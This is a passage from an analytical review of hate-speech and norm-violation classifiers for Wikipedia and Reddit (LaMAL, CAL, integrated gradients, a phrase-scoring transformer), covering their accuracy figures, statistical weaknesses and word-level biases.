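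The first task was to separate these 639 edits from the 30,045 regular ones. DistilBERT recognised 93.3% of the hate speech and 99.3% of the regular edits, and RoBERTa 88.1% and 99.4%. At those rates DistilBERT would catch about 596 hate speech edits and wrongly flag about 198 regular ones, a precision of 75%. FeDAL's precision was about 45%, but LaMAL had an easier task because Freitas dos Santos left out the other 1,755 vandalism edits, which are harder to detect because they contain no hate speech. The corrected spelling also makes insults easier to recognise than they would be in new edits, where vandals often misspell them to get past filters.

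In the thesis, DistilBERT's lead in catching hate speech is statistically significant (p = 0.041). An earlier run of the same experiment, in 2023, showed no significant difference (recalls of 92.2% and 87.4%), so the lead is uncertain.

The second task was to assign the hate speech edits to their classes.

| Class | Edits | RoBERTa recall | DistilBERT recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 233 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
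| Insult and ableism | 212 | 0.780 | 0.755 |
| Swearing | 126 | 0.748 | 0.818 |
| LGBTQIA+ attack | 109 | 0.885 | 0.867 |
| Misogyny | 56 | 0.724 | 0.581 |
| Racism | 32 | 0.629 | 0.752 |

The models differed significantly only on misogyny (p = 0.041). With six comparisons, there is about a one in four chance of at least one significant difference even if the models are equally good. The racism figures are the least reliable, because each test set contained only about six racist edits, so a single mistake changes recall by about 16 percentage points. The thesis does not report precision for this task, and a model that put every edit in every class would have 100% recall.

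### How integrated gradients scores a word

A language model converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers. The gradient for a word measures how much the model's output would change if those numbers changed slightly. The gradient at the finished sentence can mislead on its own. Once an insult has brought the model's output probability close to 100%, changing the insult slightly barely affects the output, so the insult's gradient is close to zero even though it determined the result.

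Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from an empty input, in which all the numbers are zero, and moving in a straight line to the real sentence. It adds up the gradients along the way:

*r*(*x*ᵢ) = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*M*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *x* is the real sentence, *x̄* is the empty input, *M* is the model's output for a class such as swearing, and α runs from 0 at the empty input to 1 at the real sentence. The result, *r*(*x*ᵢ), is the relevance score of word *i*. Software approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at *m* evenly spaced points and taking the average:

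*r*(*x*ᵢ) ≈ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) × (1/*m*) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂*M*(*x̄* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ

Between 20 and 300 points are usually enough. For example, if a toy model has a single input *x* and outputs *x*², its gradient is 2*x*, and the exact score as *x* goes from 0 to 1 is 1. Four points give an estimate of 1.25, 20 give 1.05 and 300 give 1.003.

The exact score in this example equals the whole change in the output. In general, the exact scores of all the words add up to the difference between the output for the real sentence and the output for the empty input, which LIME does not guarantee. However, most points on the line between the two inputs do not correspond to any real text, so the exact scores depend partly on how the model responds to inputs that nobody could write.

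LaMAL shades words green if they pushed the model towards the class and red if they pushed it away. To summarise a whole class, Freitas dos Santos adds up a word's scores over all the places where it occurs:

*s*ᵥ(*w*) = Σᵤ₌₁ᵏ IG(*w*ᵤ, *v*)

In this formula, *w*ᵤ is the *u*th of the *k* occurrences of word *w*, and *v* is the class. A common word can therefore outrank a more decisive one. A word that scores 0.1 in each of 100 occurrences gets a total of 10, while a slur that scores 0.9 in each of ten gets 9. The charts in the thesis also show how often each word occurs, which helps readers notice this.

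### Faulty logic and words that name a group

DistilBERT's and RoBERTa's lists of the top 20 words for swearing differ on six words, and so do their lists for hate speech as a whole. In one edit, "man" counted towards swearing for RoBERTa but had no effect for DistilBERT. One cause is that the models divide text differently, with DistilBERT splitting "nerd" into "ne" and "rd" while RoBERTa keeps it whole. The choice of model affects the reasons an editor gets, as the choice of training method does with FeDAL.

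Some of the top words for swearing are unrelated to it, such as "307" and a lone "s". Freitas dos Santos sees this as an advantage of the explanations, because members who notice such words can tell that the model relies on faulty logic and give it more examples. A recall figure would not have revealed the problem, but the word list doesn't show what caused it. A high total for "307" could come from one edit that repeats it many times or from several edits by the same vandal. New examples would correct the fault only if some of them contained "307" without any swearing.

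A more serious problem is that DistilBERT's top word for hate speech overall is "gay", while RoBERTa's is a common swear word. Vandals often use "gay" as an insult, and 109 of the 639 edits attack LGBTQIA+ people, so a high total is not surprising. But the word also names a group, and in many Wikipedia articles it is the correct word. If DistilBERT has learned to treat it as a violation wherever it appears, the system will block honest edits to those articles and show "gay" as the reason, which many of the editors would find offensive.

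The totals can't show whether this happens, because Freitas dos Santos calculated them only on hate speech. The high recall on regular edits can't rule it out either, since perhaps few of those edits contain the word. The regular edits that the model wrongly flagged would be better evidence.

### Borrowing examples from other communities

LaMAL has a fixed output for each of its six classes, so a community that starts to object to something new would need a new model. It also has few examples of the rarer classes. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer developed Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to address both problems. They worked with Stephen Cranefield and Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu, who supervised Freitas dos Santos during a research visit to New Zealand.

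CAL leaves DistilBERT's weights unchanged and inserts small trainable networks, called adapters, between its layers. An adapter typically has about 3% as many weights as the full model. In CAL, each adapter compresses the 768 numbers that represent each word at a given layer to 48, sets negative values to zero, and expands the result back to 768. Each class of violation has its own adapter, so a community can add a class without retraining the others.

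An adapter first learns from another community's data and then from Wikipedia edits, in blocks of 256. Half of each block belongs to the class and half to other classes of hate speech. If there are too few examples, CAL creates variations by replacing words with synonyms and deleting random words. A deletion can remove the insult, so members would have to check the new versions' labels.

The swearing examples come from software engineers' Slack chats. The examples of insults and sexual harassment come from ConvAbuse, a collection of abuse that people directed at chatbots. The examples for the other three classes come from DynamicGenerated, a hate speech dataset that researchers built with help from people and machine learning models. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for adapters tested on Wikipedia edits after three kinds of training.

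| Class | Outside examples | Outside data only | Wikipedia only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 349 | 0.347 | 0.852 | 0.883 |
| Insult and ableism | 273 | 0.601 | 0.648 | 0.724 |
| Sexual harassment | 456 | 0.741 | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| Racism | 512 | 0.604 | 0.800 | 0.885 |
| LGBTQIA+ attack | 512 | 0.398 | 0.823 | 0.905 |
| Misogyny | 512 | 0.555 | 0.488 | 0.792 |

Training on both kinds of data gave the best F1 score in every class. *Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation* reports a significant improvement over Wikipedia data alone, except for sexual harassment and for precision on racism. Its p-values for recall on swearing (0.065) and F1 on racism (0.084) are also above the usual threshold of 0.05.

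These scores look better than they are. They are probably averages of two results, one for edits in the class and one for all the others, and in such an average a recall of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a single class, F1 always lies between precision and recall, but the swearing adapter trained only on Slack has a precision of 0.509, a recall of 0.507 and an F1 of 0.347.

Adding outside data to the Wikipedia data greatly improved the detection of misogyny. With Wikipedia data alone, the average recall was 0.509, which suggests that the adapter found almost no misogynistic edits. With both kinds of data, the average precision, recall and F1 are consistent with an adapter that recognises only about 52% of misogynistic edits and 98.5% of the others.

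The word scores help to explain why outside data alone worked so badly. In the Slack data, "gay" and several sexual words were strong signs of swearing, so the adapter misclassified Wikipedia edits containing those words. After the update on Wikipedia edits, "gay" became more relevant to LGBTQIA+ attacks, while general sexual words and swear words became less relevant. For racism, the update increased the relevance of "Jew", "Muslim" and a racial slur and reduced that of swear words. Freitas dos Santos suspects that 32 racist edits were too few to complete this change, and that the remaining influence of swear words is why precision on racism fell from 0.866 to 0.829.

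He and his colleagues interpret such shifts as differences between communities' views of a violation. The way researchers collected each dataset probably matters as much. People who insult a chatbot are not a community with a shared norm, and DynamicGenerated did not come from one community's conversations.

CAL also trains and tests only on hate speech. Within that set, the word "Muslim" is a sensible clue that an edit is racist rather than, say, sexual harassment, but it is not evidence that an edit is hateful. A community would need another model to filter out regular edits first, and any mistakes by that filter would carry over to CAL.

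### Whether explanations change readers' ratings

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues tested whether CAL's explanations influence how people judge hate speech. They recruited 114 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 38. Everyone saw the same 20 sentences, ten for racism and ten for misogyny. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that a sentence was racist or misogynistic, then rated it again with an explanation, which gave 4,560 ratings in total.

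Each group saw a different layout. The first highlighted words within the sentence, the second listed the words with the highest summed scores for the class, and the third showed both. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate ratings from the layout, the sentence, the individual participant, and the participant's gender and ethnicity.

No layout had a significant effect on the ratings (p = 0.72 for highlighted words, 0.98 for the list and 0.98 for the combination). No layout did significantly better than another, and neither gender nor ethnicity made a significant difference. Ratings depended strongly on the participant and the sentence.

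Freitas dos Santos and colleagues think that participants had already made up their minds, because the sentences were explicit and the model mostly agreed with them, which would leave the explanations little to change. One participant wrote that the scores "confirmed my thoughts", except for a couple of sentences that the model rated as more harmful than the participant did.

The study could also have missed a real effect. The researchers chose the group size to detect a large effect, 0.84 standard deviations. They also seem to have analysed each sentence with and without its explanation as two unrelated sentences, because the analysis gives the sentences up to 38 degrees of freedom, too many for 20 sentences. That would waste the main strength of the design, in which the same person rates the same sentence twice. It would also help explain why the standard error for highlighted words (0.63)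 is nearly three times the size of the estimated effect (−0.22). The responses are public, so other researchers could compare each participant's two ratings of a sentence directly.

The researchers base the benefits they describe on a few written comments. One participant called the highlighting "strangely unfocused" in places. Another noticed that the model had not highlighted a phrase with a racist meaning. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues conclude that explanations can prompt people to correct a model and can reveal faults that recall and precision do not show. This is plausible, but only four of the 114 comments were about the model's accuracy, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's corrections improved the model.

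The study also did not test whether explanations help people who break a norm without meaning to, which is their main purpose. The participants judged other people's sentences, and none of them wrote a sentence, had it blocked or tried to rewrite it. The sentences were also too explicit to show whether explanations help with borderline cases. The researchers describe a related experiment by Arora and colleagues, in which people edited hotel reviews to make a model less confident in its classification. Explanations of single reviews did not help them predict the model's output, but a general list of influential words helped them lower its confidence. A list of summed scores might therefore help honest editors fix their sentences, but it might also help vandals get theirs past the filter.

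### Newer models and a more readable alternative

A community can now give its written rules to a general-purpose language model and ask whether a comment breaks them, without training its own model. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, tests GPT-5 Mini, Gemini Flash and four open models this way. It compares 11 versions of the prompt on the open models and finds that the choice of prompt matters less for larger models. With a small model, a community's decisions may therefore depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the rules. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt alone can never fully control what a model does, even as models improve.

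Written rules may also leave out much of what moderators enforce. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tested several models on comments from 97 Reddit communities. Moderators had removed half of the comments. ChatGPT had an average F1 of 0.70 when it was given only the community's name and 0.68 when it was also given the rules. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, reached 0.81 after training on each community's past removals. The gap was far wider in a fantasy football community, where ChatGPT scored 0.48 with the rules and BERT scored 0.82. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better than that version of ChatGPT, but they too would need examples to learn moderators' habits that are missing from the written rules.

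Kim and colleagues identify those habits using a more interpretable model, the Partial Attention Transformer. During training, it cuts a random stretch out of a comment, scores the stretch and the remainder separately, and adds the two scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Once trained, it can score any short phrase by the probability that moderators would remove a comment containing it. Kim and colleagues chose this model over methods such as LIME because those methods explain one case at a time and their scores are not probabilities.

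The same objection applies to integrated gradients. Unlike LaMAL's totals, these phrase scores don't grow with a word's frequency, so they are easier to compare between communities. In the fantasy football community, phrases such as "should I use" score highly. This fits a rule against starting threads about one's own team, so a member could understand the reason and act on it.

The model becomes less accurate as its explanations become easier to read. It is nearly as accurate as BERT when it processes a whole comment in two pieces (an F1 of 0.80), but its F1 drops to 0.69 when it uses three-word phrases. The design is also only partly interpretable, because a BERT network still calculates each phrase's score in a way nobody can read.

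Like LaMAL, the phrase scores revealed a suspicious word, "mod" (short for moderator), which scored above 0.9 in 12 communities. Kim and colleagues generated 50 comments that mention moderators without criticising them, and 16 of their 60 classifiers flagged all 50. They also checked the real comments and found that in 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of comments containing "mod". They suggest that many communities may tolerate little discussion of moderators, critical or not.

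That removal rate is inflated because half of the comments in the data are removals, compared with about 5% on Reddit. At Reddit's normal rate, the 90% would fall to roughly 32%. Most comments that mention a moderator would then stay up even in those communities, so a classifier that flags all of them has learned the wrong rule. The same kind of test would work for LaMAL. Running DistilBERT on fifty ordinary sentences from Wikipedia biographies that contain the word "gay" would show whether it flags the word even when it isn't used as an insult.
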